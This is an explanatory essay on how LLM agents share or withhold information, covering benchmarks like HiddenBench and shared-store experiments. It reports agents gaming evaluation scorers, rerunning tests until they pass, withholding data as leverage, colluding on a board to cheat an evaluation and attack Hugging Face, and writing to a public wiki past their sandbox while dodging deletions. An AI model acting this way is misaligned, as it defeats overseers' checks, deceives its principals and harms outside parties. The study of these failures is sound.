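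The evidence so far supports the weak form of the claim about information structure, which is that unequal information makes manipulation possible, but conflicting interests and the model's own tendencies determine whether it happens. With the same prompts, o4-mini kings told the truth in 3 of 6 rounds, o3 kings in 4 of 43, and kings from the other four models never did. Developers still have good reason to worry about unequal information, since most of these kings exploited it almost every time.

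### Verification and disclosure

Verification gives the receiver a way to check what the sender says, and it works best against cheap talk. If the manager can look up how much computing time a job needs, the specialist has no reason to be vague, and both are better off. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) make a similar argument about language-model systems, where agents often attach written reasoning to their actions. They warn that without verification, this reasoning may degenerate into persuasive cheap talk.

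But checking statements for truth doesn't help the judge, since the prosecutor's report is already accurate. It also doesn't help the reviewer whose coding agent reran the test until it passed. In both cases, the receiver needs to control what the sender investigates. The reviewer could choose the tests and fix the number of runs in advance.

Verification can also reveal hidden actions. Suppose the supervisor plants three false references in a list, bringing it to 40 entries, and asks the sub-agent to check them all. If the sub-agent checks a random half and approves the rest, it will approve at least one false reference 88% of the time, so the supervisor can usually catch the skipped work without rereading any sources. But this test can't distinguish laziness from incompetence, so the supervisor may still not know whether to monitor the sub-agent more closely or use a different model.

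Agents that can inspect one another may still fail to catch a manipulator. In one logged run from *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), six agents played eight rounds of a game in which they contributed to a common fund, exchanged private messages and could inspect one another. The gap between what the designated manipulator promised and what it contributed averaged 7.5 tokens per round. Its exploitation score was 0.575, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. One agent inspected the manipulator in the first round, but the detection rate for the run was zero.

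Detecting a lie is of little use to agents that can't act on it. In a separate test, Borah gave models the previous state of the pool and everyone's extractions, and asked whether the king's announcement was accurate. The o4-mini model was always right, but its groups still collapsed after an average of 1.2 rounds under an announcing king. Peasants can't stop the king from emptying the pool, even when they know it is lying. Limiting what the leader could take was more effective. Groups survived almost twice as long under a boss as under an ordinary king.

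Disclosure is the better remedy when an agent leaves information out. Requiring every seller to publish its score would revive the collapsed market. Unravelling might do the same without a rule if buyers could check the scores and knew that every seller had one. The coding agent would disclose by handing over the log of all ten runs instead of a sentence about one.

Software teams have an advantage over markets and courts. The program that assembles an agent's context can record everything the agent received, so an operator can find out whether a silent sub-agent had something to report, which restores the condition that unravelling depends on. Somebody still has to read the record, and Rauba and colleagues point out that checking intermediate work takes significant resources, which is often why the principal delegated the task. A supervisor could read a random sample of the records, as long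 as the sub-agents don't know in advance which ones.

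## Putting together what different agents know

Agents that want the same outcome gain nothing by deceiving one another, but each may still know something that the others need. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner worked out a theory of such groups in a book of 1972. A team, in their sense, is a group whose members share one payoff function but receive different information. Member $i$ sees a signal $t_i$ and follows a rule $s_i$ that assigns an action to every signal it might see. The team problem is to choose all the rules together so that the expected payoff is as high as possible:

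$$\max_{s_1,\dots,s_n}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u\big(s_1(t_1),\dots,s_n(t_n),\theta\big)\big],$$

where $\theta$ is the unknown state of the world.

Suppose the website repair from the earlier example needs three agents instead of two. The fault is still equally likely to be in the database or the network, and each agent still has its own log, which is right 80% of the time, independently of the others.

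| What the agents tell one another | Best rule | Repair succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Each follows its own log | 51% |
| One agent reports its log | All follow that log | 80% |
| All three report their logs | All follow the majority | 90% |

Without messages, the three logs are almost useless, because agents who ignored them and always worked on the database would succeed 50% of the time. Agents can also get stuck with that poor rule, because the success rate falls to 40% if only one of them starts following its own log.

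### Why team plans are hard to compute

Most tasks take several steps, and agents observe something new at each one. A plan must give an action for every sequence of observations an agent might make. With two possible observations per step, there are 31 such sequences over five decisions. If there are also two possible actions, one agent has $2^{31}$ possible plans, or about two billion, and two agents have $2^{62}$ possible pairs.

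A central controller that receives every agent's observations can condense them into a probability for each possible state and work out the best next actions from those probabilities, without comparing whole plans. An agent in a team can't do this, because its best action also depends on what its partner is about to do, which depends on observations only the partner has made. Changing one action in one agent's plan can change the best actions in many parts of the other's, so a planner has to judge the two plans together.

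In 2002, Daniel Bernstein and three colleagues proved that decentralising the problem makes it much harder. When the number of steps is limited, a computer can solve the centralised version using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The decentralised version is complete for the complexity class NEXP, even with only two agents, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. The known exact methods can take doubly exponential time.

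The result describes the worst case for agents that can't tell each other everything. If agents can send unlimited messages instantly and without penalty, they can share every observation, and each can then do the central controller's calculation. The language-model agents in the experiments below could all send messages without penalty, so this kind of complexity doesn't explain their failures.

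### Hidden profiles

People often fail to pool what they know even when they can talk freely. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 with groups of students choosing a candidate for student president.

In their design, which psychologists call a hidden profile, four panel members compare Anna, who has five merits, with Bernard, who has three. All four know Bernard's three merits and one of Anna's. Each also knows one merit of Anna's that nobody else knows. Every member therefore counts three merits for Bernard and two for Anna, and a vote would go 4–0 to Bernard, the weaker candidate.

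Discussion helps less than one might expect, because a fact that all four members know has four chances to come up, while a fact that only one knows has one. If each member mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3, a shared merit comes up with probability $1-0.7^4\approx0.76$ and a private one with probability 0.3. After the discussion, a member knows 2.9 of Anna's merits on average and all three of Bernard's, and has learned enough to rank Anna first only 22% of the time. Stasser and Titus explained their results by biased sampling of this kind. *Consilience* (2026) recounts a 2012 meta-analysis which found that groups talk much more about shared information than about what only one member knows. It also found that groups whose information is divided among members are significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all know everything.

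### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turns the hidden profile into HiddenBench, a benchmark for language models. In one task, four community leaders must choose where to evacuate a village.

| Who knows it | Clue |
| --- | --- |
| All four | West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready with supplies |
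| All four | East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers |
| All four | North Hill has a school that lacks privacy, and a mudslide blocks the walking trails to it |
| Agent 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| Agent 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| Agent 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| Agent 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

North Hill is the right answer, although it looks worst based on the shared clues alone. The private clues of agents 1 and 2 together imply that the bridge is about to flood, and those of agents 3 and 4 together imply that a fire has closed the tunnel. Nothing blocks the driveway to North Hill. No single private clue is enough to identify the right answer, and the agents don't know that their clues differ.

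HiddenBench has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and selected the other 57 from 200 that they had GPT-4.1 generate. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time with all the clues and at most 20% of the time with only their own.

Li and colleagues found that, across 15 models, single agents with all the clues were right 80.7% of the time, but accuracy was 30.1% when the clues were split among several agents who could talk to each other. Accuracy before discussion was only 8% to 22%, so talking helped most models, though GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from it. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67% after discussion, 31 percentage points below its own score with all the clues. The gap was 75 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

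The 50-point gap applies to tasks designed so that the shared clues mislead. If those clues had pointed to the right answer, the agents could have done well without any discussion.

People also struggled when Li and colleagues gave three of the tasks to 96 participants in groups of four. Their accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it. People who had all the clues scored 60.4%, so discussion closed just over half of the gap. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, which closed less than a third of the gap to the 73.3% it scored with all the clues.

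### Clues that nobody mentions

The agents could have failed to share their clues or failed to combine them. To find out which, Li and colleagues put everything each agent knew into its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were then right 92.6% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Flash groups 98.2%. Adding an agent that only summarised what the others had said helped much less, leaving GPT-4.1 groups right 24.1% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Flash groups 71.3%. So the main problem was that agents did not share their clues. In the weaker groups, an agent would agree to the leading option before anyone had shared a private clue. Agents in the stronger groups pointed out when a clue was new to them and asked what else was missing.

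An agent that thinks everyone has the same briefing has little reason to repeat it, and it can't tell which one of its eight clues the others lack. That assumption explains only part of the failure. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed, accuracy on three tasks rose from 23% to 37%. Instructing them to share everything raised it to 47%, still well below the 73% achieved by an agent that had all the clues. The standard prompt also asked for messages of one or two sentences, which may have discouraged agents from listing all their clues.

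Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either. Accuracy was 11% after 5 rounds, 23% after 15 and 13% after 20, although the final drop could be noise. Instructing one of the four agents to disagree with the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49% but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%.

Larger groups mostly did worse, with 51% accuracy for three GPT-4.1 agents and 2% for seven. However, each group size had different tasks, and groups of five or more had only five tasks. *SILO-BENCH* (2026) tested distributed computation and found the same weakness on a larger scale. Its agents communicated actively, but groups of more than 50 never solved the hardest tasks.

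Sharing information is not always enough. IEEE Spectrum's *AI’s Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse* describes teams of medical agents that often mentioned information that could have led to the right diagnosis, but lost it by the final stages. A confident majority ignored or overruled a correct minority in 24% to 38% of cases, depending on the dataset. The results may differ from HiddenBench's because HiddenBench's clues are decisive once everybody has read them, whereas doctors have to weigh conflicting evidence.

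### A procedure for the discussion

Li and colleagues also tried a short procedure in which the agents are not told that their clues differ. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

| Model | Free discussion, all 65 tasks | Free discussion, 18 tasks | Procedure, same 18 tasks |
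| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 4% | 80% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 55% | 17% | 73% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 39% | 4% | 74% |

The procedure seems to work, but the comparison on the 18 tasks probably exaggerates its effect. Fifteen of those tasks were a random sample from the benchmark, yet all three models did far worse on the 18 than on the full set. Measured against the full set, the improvement for Gemini-2.5-Flash is 18 points instead of 55.

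Asking agents for objections suits hidden profiles especially well because the private clues are often the best arguments against the leading option. An agent looking for a reason not to go to West City will naturally mention the dam. Asking for objections might help less when the private clues mostly support the option the team already favours.

Developers could also train models to share information. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) trained models this way, and their scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following changed by less than one percentage point. On HiddenBench, it counts a private fact as shared if at least 60% of the fact's content words appear in a message from the agent that held it, so a message denying the fact could also count.

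### Agents that know what they are missing

Some of the same models share everything when they know that they have only part of the information. In *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025), two agents reconstruct a row of coloured shapes. Alice knows the order of the shapes but not their colours, and Bob knows each shape's colour but not the order. Each agent works on its own copy of the solution and sends messages to the other. The prompts state what information each agent lacks and what the other has.

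The table shows the percentage of 30 five-piece puzzles that pairs solved within ten turns. With detailed feedback, an agent learned after each turn which positions were wrong, either in its own solution or in both agents' solutions.

| Model | No feedback | Detailed, own solution | Detailed, both solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 4.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53 | 100 | 97 |
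| Claude 3.5 | 67 | 87 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 63 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2-11B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 pairs usually exchanged everything they knew and finished in two turns, and they solved every puzzle with 20 pieces. Most of the other models shared one piece of information at a time, while GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.2-11B agents tended to ignore each other's messages. With every model, a single agent that had all the information solved at least 80% of five-piece puzzles, so reasoning was not the obstacle.

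Extra feedback made Claude 3.5 perform considerably worse. Alice learned which of Bob's positions were wrong but couldn't see his solution, so she could do little with the information. Cadet and colleagues suggest that the feedback overloaded the agents.

GPT-5 solved every AsymPuzl puzzle but did badly on HiddenBench, probably partly because of what agents know about each other's knowledge. Bob can see from his prompt that he needs the order and that Alice has it, while an agent in the evacuation task has no sign that anything is missing. Cadet and colleagues had a similar problem while writing their prompts. Some agents didn't share information at first, apparently because they assumed their partner could see their actions, so the researchers added to the prompts that only messages were visible.

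But the two tasks differ in other ways too. AsymPuzl has only two agents and no misleading clues, and the HiddenBench score was for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A cleaner test would give the same model HiddenBench tasks with and without a sentence about private clues. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) used a prompt telling agents that each held one private piece of information and that the answer might depend on what the others held. Scores obtained with that prompt aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues.

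An agent that knows what its partner lacks must still write a useful message. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, studied a joint task in which each participant had only part of the information. They proved that instructions in such a task are fully actionable only if the speaker follows the philosopher Paul Grice's cooperative principle, under which speakers are truthful, relevant and clear, and say as much as the listener needs. The models they tested followed the principle only partly.

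### When helping costs nothing

An agent may also know what a colleague needs and still not send it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with groups of ten agents, all running on the same model, with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four particular pieces. A public directory listed who held every piece, so agents knew whom to ask.

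In each of 20 rounds, an agent could request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it liked. Sending was free, and the sender kept its own copy. A finished task earned \$10,000 for the agent that submitted it. Each agent had instructions to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate. Helping therefore served that goal but did not change the helper's own revenue.

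The best policy is simply to ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for, and submit as soon as you can. An agent can request pieces in one round and submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about $10\times2\times10=200$ tasks. A program that followed this policy finished 204, which Yadav and colleagues used as the ceiling.

Groups running on OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini and 79% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which did best. The agents in every group had the same kind of information about one another, so the strong form of the claim about information structure can't explain these differences.

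### Unwilling or unable

A group can leave tasks unfinished because agents don't send what others ask for, or because they don't ask and submit properly. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece and the agents only had to reply. In the other, software answered every request truthfully and the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives finished tasks as a percentage of the ceiling.

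| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash agents were willing to help but bad at asking for information. The o3 agents were good at asking but unwilling to help, since they performed almost as well as possible when software supplied the replies and failed when the group depended on their own replies. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini all withheld information.

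Other evidence supports this for o3. Its agents answered only 60% of requests when nothing was automated, and they exchanged 29 messages per finished task, compared with 3 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. The agents wrote private thoughts before acting, and 39% of o3's contained explicit talk of withholding or leverage. In one, the agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". No thoughts from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 contained such talk.

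Some of the withholding may have come from a misunderstanding. One o3 agent planned to send nothing until it had replies, so that it could keep what it needed, but it would have kept its pieces even if it had sent them.

The evidence that o3-mini agents were unwilling to help is weak. They answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated, and only 0.1% of their thoughts mentioned withholding or leverage. Automating the requests cut their output by two thirds, which is odd, because extra requests shouldn't make a willing agent less helpful. In those runs they submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they already held every piece, compared with 71% for GPT-5-mini and 43% for o3. Failing to submit finished work is not withholding, so the middle column overstates unwillingness. The many automatic requests may have distracted the o3-mini agents.

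In networks without a directory, agents may also be willing and able to help but not know whom to ask. *DecArena* (2026) checks for this by telling agents to help whenever possible, without telling them who has what. If groups do no better with the instruction, unwillingness was probably not the main problem.

### Protocols, bonuses and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies separately. The first wrote the best policy into the prompt. The second paid an agent a bonus of \$1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece it sent. The third, which they call limited visibility, hid the other agents' revenues. The numbers are again percentages of the ceiling.

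| Model | No remedy | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Limited visibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
| o3 | 17 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect if its agents could help but saw no reason to. Yadav and colleagues conclude more generally that protocols help incompetent agents and bonuses help unwilling ones. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this rule. It was nearly perfect at asking and submitting, yet the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. That makes sense, because the protocol also tells agents to send whatever others request.

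The protocol gave the agents no new facts about the task or each other, but it raised DeepSeek-R1's score from below half of the ceiling to the highest in the table. An instruction to each agent can therefore matter a great deal even when the information structure already lets everyone see who has what.

Limited visibility is the only one of the three remedies that changes what agents see. It noticeably helped five of the eight models, and Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing others' revenues had encouraged rivalry. But this condition also removed public system messages and each agent's record of its own past thoughts. An o3 agent that had decided to bargain could no longer reread its plan, so the improvement may have had little to do with hiding revenues. Claude Sonnet 4's output dropped by 15%, perhaps because it had used the public information to track progress, but results varied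 enough between runs that the drop could be due to chance.

The failures persisted with more time or more agents. Given 30 rounds instead of 20, o3 groups still reached only about a quarter of the ceiling. With 20 agents, the ceiling roughly doubled to 400 tasks, but DeepSeek-R1 groups finished 82, no more than groups of ten had.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between general capability and performance ($r=0.16$), but they tested only eight models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The models date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer ones. In AsymPuzl, the strongest models were the ones that shared everything, so o3's behaviour may be peculiar to that model rather than a trend.

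## Coordination through shared stores, boards and files

The o3 agents in Yadav's experiment held information that other agents needed and often ignored requests for it. If agents leave their results in a shared artifact, others can fetch them without asking. A shared artifact is a file, store, board or other object that one agent changes and another later reads.

The sender of a message picks its recipients, and software puts the text into their contexts. A shared artifact has no addressee, so anyone with access can read it, and it outlasts its author. If a tester messages a coder that the login page crashes, and a fresh agent then takes over the coder's job, the new agent won't know about the crash. If the tester had added the crash to a shared bug list instead, the new coder and everyone else on the team could read about it. But the entry has no effect until somebody opens the list, and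 the tester may never find out whether anyone did.

Some cases are hard to classify. A post on a board may be addressed to a particular agent, which makes it a message that anyone can read. An agent may also keep notes for itself where others can open them, and so share them without meaning to.

### Termites, blackboards and tuples

In 1959, the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word "stigmergy" to describe how termites build their nests. A termite drops a pellet of soil, and the growing pile prompts others to add theirs, so the insects raise pillars and arches without a plan. The word now covers any coordination through traces left in a shared environment, without direct messages. Language-model agents can build this way too. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite a simulated world in which later agents used devices left by earlier ones as blueprints.

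In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program, around a shared data structure called a blackboard. Some modules posted guesses about syllables, others combined these into words, and others combined the words into phrases. A scheduler ran whichever module could use the latest change to the blackboard, so the modules never called one another directly.

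In the 1980s, David Gelernter and Nicholas Carriero developed Linda, a set of operations that let separate programs coordinate through a pool of records called a tuple space. A program can add a record, copy one or remove one. It requests a record by describing its contents, for example as beginning with "temperature", so it doesn't need to know which program wrote it. If no record matches, the program waits until one does.

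Both designs prevent a reader from looking before the writer has written anything. Hearsay-II's scheduler ran the reader once there was something to read, and Linda made the reader wait until there was. The stores that language-model agents use often do neither, so an agent that looks too early finds nothing and has to decide for itself whether to look again.

### One run with a shared store

The experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues shows how much can depend on that decision. Each run had four agents using the same model. In one run with GPT-6 Astra, the first agent had to compute $C_B$, the sum of the digits of 861298, and report $C_A$ times $C_B$. The second had to compute $C_A$, the sum of the digits of 659838, and report the same product. Neither had the other's number. The other two each had to find the eighth term of a sequence, which they could do alone.

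The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, meant to save it from repeating calculations. At each step, an agent could list the entry names, read or write an entry, or submit its answer. It could take up to 20 steps and see its own earlier steps, but never another agent's. Entries didn't show who had written them.

| Step | First agent | Second agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
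| 0 | Lists the store, which is empty | Lists the store, which is empty |
| 1 | Saves 34 as $C_B$ | Saves 39 as $C_A$ |
| 2 | Lists the store and sees both names | Lists the store and sees both names |
| 3 | Reads $C_A$ and gets 39 | Reads $C_B$ and gets 34 |
| 4 | Lists the store again | Lists the store again |
| 5 | Submits 1,326 | Submits 1,326 |

The run took just under three minutes. The two agents with sequences both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", so one answer overwrote the other. The agent that had saved 52 read the entry back, got 77, noted that this was wrong and submitted 52.

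With private stores and the same prompts, GPT-6 Astra pairs never achieved joint success, which requires both agents with halves to submit the right product or sum. This was true in both the original set-up and the second researcher's rebuild. In every run, at least one of the two agents still saved something. The agents also used private stores more than shared ones, averaging 6.2 operations each instead of 5.0 in the original and 8.5 instead of 5.3 in the rebuild, and they kept checking their stores even though nobody else could add anything to them.

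### Saving a result and looking again

The prompt included instructions to keep working through obstacles where reasonably possible and to check the workspace again before submitting. Removing the second instruction almost entirely stopped GPT-6 Astra agents from reading one another's entries in both the original and the rebuild, and the step-by-step records show why.

Every agent with half a problem listed the store at the start, when it was still empty, and the partner typically saved its half one step later. When told to check again, 99 of 100 of these agents in the original set-up and 97 of 100 in the rebuild listed the store after their partner had written to it. Without that instruction, none did. Some had already submitted an answer by the time their partner wrote to it, and others kept working but never looked again.

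The instruction mentioned only checking, but removing it also reduced writing. At least one agent in the pair saved something in all 50 runs with the instruction, but without it this happened in only 28 runs in the original and 23 in the rebuild. Perhaps an agent that expects to return to its workspace has more reason to leave something there.

In the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, too, agents that saved something were more likely to look again. With the instruction, the counts from the original set-up imply that both agents saved something in 17 runs and only one did in 16. Thirty-four agents read their partner's half, and 32 of them were in the 16 runs where both succeeded. So in the runs where only one agent saved something, at most two of the 16 agents that had saved nothing read their partner's half.

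### Nine models, same store

The main study covered nine models. The table gives percentages of valid runs, and the first three columns of figures come from the original set-up. "Saved" means at least one agent with half a problem wrote to the store, and "read" means at least one of the four agents read an entry another had written. The last two columns show reads in the rebuilt set-up, first with the original prompts and then with prompts the second researcher wrote.

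| Model | Saved | Read | Joint success | Read, rebuild | Read, new wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 100 | no valid runs |
| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 100 | 68 | too few runs | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 100 | 92 | 31 | 84 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69 | 53 | 24 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
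| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A more advanced model wasn't necessarily more likely to coordinate. OpenAI's smallest model coordinated in most runs and Google's Pro model in none, while Anthropic's smaller model coordinated far more often than its larger one. The models differed mainly in whether their agents saved anything. Across both set-ups, a listing showed an agent another agent's entry in 501 runs, and in 493 of those an agent went on to read an entry written by another.

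The researchers also placed both halves in the store before some runs began. Claude Sonnet 5 pairs then succeeded in 48 of 50 runs in the original and all 50 in the rebuild, and Gemini 3.7 Flash pairs succeeded in every run. These agents could use a partner's result, but in the ordinary runs there was usually none to find.

This complicates the claim that information structure shapes behaviour, because agents decide what goes into a store even when the operator decides who can read it. All nine models had the same access and prompts, yet a GPT-6 Astra agent usually had its partner's half available, and a Gemini 3.7 Flash agent never did. The agents' own behaviour therefore created part of the information structure, so one can't cleanly separate its effect from the model's.

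### The second researcher's wording

The second researcher first ran the experiment with prompts written from a description of the design, before seeing the originals. In these prompts, the researcher told each agent that its assignment did not include the other value, and described the storage as belonging to the workspace. GPT-6 Astra agents still read one another's entries in 41 of 50 runs, but both agents got the right answer in only 13. Coordination also fell with these prompts in almost every other model that had shown any.

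Some of this drop occurred because the new software rejected replies that had a sentence before the command. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents often wrote such replies, and all 50 runs became invalid. A more tolerant rule would have accepted 308 of the 309 rejected replies. The four OpenAI models also ran with less reasoning effort than in the original. The wording may have reduced coordination too, but these data can't show by how much.

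The 34% for GPT-5 nano probably overstates its coordination. Its agents never listed the store, but they gave their entries generic names such as "calc" and "temp", and often read back a value that another agent had since written under the same name. Without these accidental reads, the count falls from 17 runs to 2.

The direct replication's rebuilt set-up reached the models through a different service, where GPT-5.4 agents often put several commands into one reply. The software rejected these replies, which left only one valid run out of 50. Both researchers belong to the same group, and the first designed the tasks for the direct replication, so the replication tests the implementation more than the design.

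### Unprompted, and coordinated?

The study's title describes the coordination as "unprompted", which is fair in that no prompt mentioned other agents or contained a request to share. But the prompt provided the store and an instruction to check it again, and the task named the quantity the agents lacked. In the original set-up, 396 of 615 reads of another agent's entry used a name from the task text. "Undisclosed" might be a better word, because the prompts concealed that other agents had access to the store.

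The agents' written reasoning suggests that few of them were looking for a partner. Of the 381 agents that had half a problem and read another agent's entry, only 21 mentioned another worker, agent or process, and none of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents did. The agents appear to have treated $C_A$ as a variable whose value they could look up in the store.

Whether reading a trace counts as coordination depends on the definition. Abrahamsson and colleagues' main measure counts any read of an entry that another agent last wrote. By that measure, the agent that found 77 instead of 52 also coordinated, although the entry was useless to it. Their joint-success measure is stricter because each agent needs the other's half. The pair with the product fitted their actions together, so they coordinated even if neither intended it. The pair with the sequences only interfered with each other.

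Coordinating in this sense doesn't make the agents cooperative. The researchers found that agents saved results about as often in a private store as in a shared one, and argue that this is evidence against an intention to signal. But the agents couldn't tell which kind of store they had, so an agent that hoped somebody would read its note would have written one in either case. A better test would be to tell some agents that others can read the store and the rest that nobody else can.

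*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) proposes a stricter condition for influence between agents. In Burgess's Promise Theory, influence can be expected to pass only if one party offers something and the other accepts it, and the receiver has the final say. The agent that read 77 and submitted 52 exercised that final say. It is harder to see who made the offer, since an agent that believes a store is its own isn't offering its notes to anyone. But Burgess allows even door handles and exit signs to make promises, so one could treat the store itself as the party making the offer, in which case the writer doesn't need to intend to communicate.

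### The board of July 2026

In a case from a few months before the experiment, agents knew that others were reading what they wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in an evaluation of their hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents communicated through a message board they had set up. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had over 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

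The agents all got their software packages from a common repository, where they could see traces of what others had fetched. On July 8, one agent started a message board there. Any agent that found the board could read every post and add its own. One wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 had joined by July 13.

Many of the first posts were questions and requests for help, but posts sharing ideas, tools and assignments soon dominated, mostly for tricking the program that scored the evaluation. Many of the agents on the board had been given tasks that were impossible as set. About 700 agents went on to attack the company Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked.

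The board combined features of messages and artifacts. Posts often named their sender and intended recipient, but everyone on the board could read them. Agents used words such as HOLD and STOP to keep others from interfering with shared tools. If an agent's environment was reset to an earlier state, the agent lost its recent memory but its posts remained. One agent that joined about ten hours after the start received the founder's research notes and then organised hundreds of others. METR estimates that this agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it.

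Some agents ran experiments that helped the group even though they risked failing their own tasks by doing so, sometimes because other agents had pressed them to. This was cooperation in the strict sense, which the shared-store experiment did not demonstrate. It was also collusion, because the group was trying to defeat the purpose of the evaluation and harmed an outside company.

The case shows what these agents could do with a board, but not how much the board changed their behaviour. METR says some of the experiments would have been impossible for an agent working alone, but it finds it hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. During the period METR studied, the agents did not find the general method of cheating they were looking for.

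Any difference between these agents and the many that never joined might be due to their tasks instead of the board, because the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give the same model the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment and let only half the agents, chosen at random, see one another's traces. METR couldn't run such a test because it had no access to the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers didn't either.

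METR's percentages are also approximate. Its investigators had too many transcripts to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### The German wiki

In May 2026, other agents began filling DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. According to Reuters, a group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour.

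*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the timeline of the agents' activity. Agents began posting collections of links to DseWiki on May 24, after some test edits on another wiki page. A moderator cleaned up on June 2. The agents then made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, stopped on June 22, and returned briefly at the start of July.

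Anyone on the internet could read this board, unlike the July one, which was inside OpenAI's systems. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that the agents' environment was supposed to let them read the web but not write to it. The agents were answering web-research questions within a time limit, and they left answers and tips on the wiki for later agents. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) adds that some posts discussed ways around the agents' restrictions.

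The wiki's administrator treated the pages as spam and deleted about 100 a day for five days, while the agents created about 400 a day, according to Gulf News. Some agents noticed that the deletions went in alphabetical order and gave backup copies names beginning with "ZZZ". One agent posted a notice that a clean-up seemed to be under way and told readers where to look if the page disappeared. The notice wasn't addressed to anyone in particular, and its author couldn't know whether anyone would read it.

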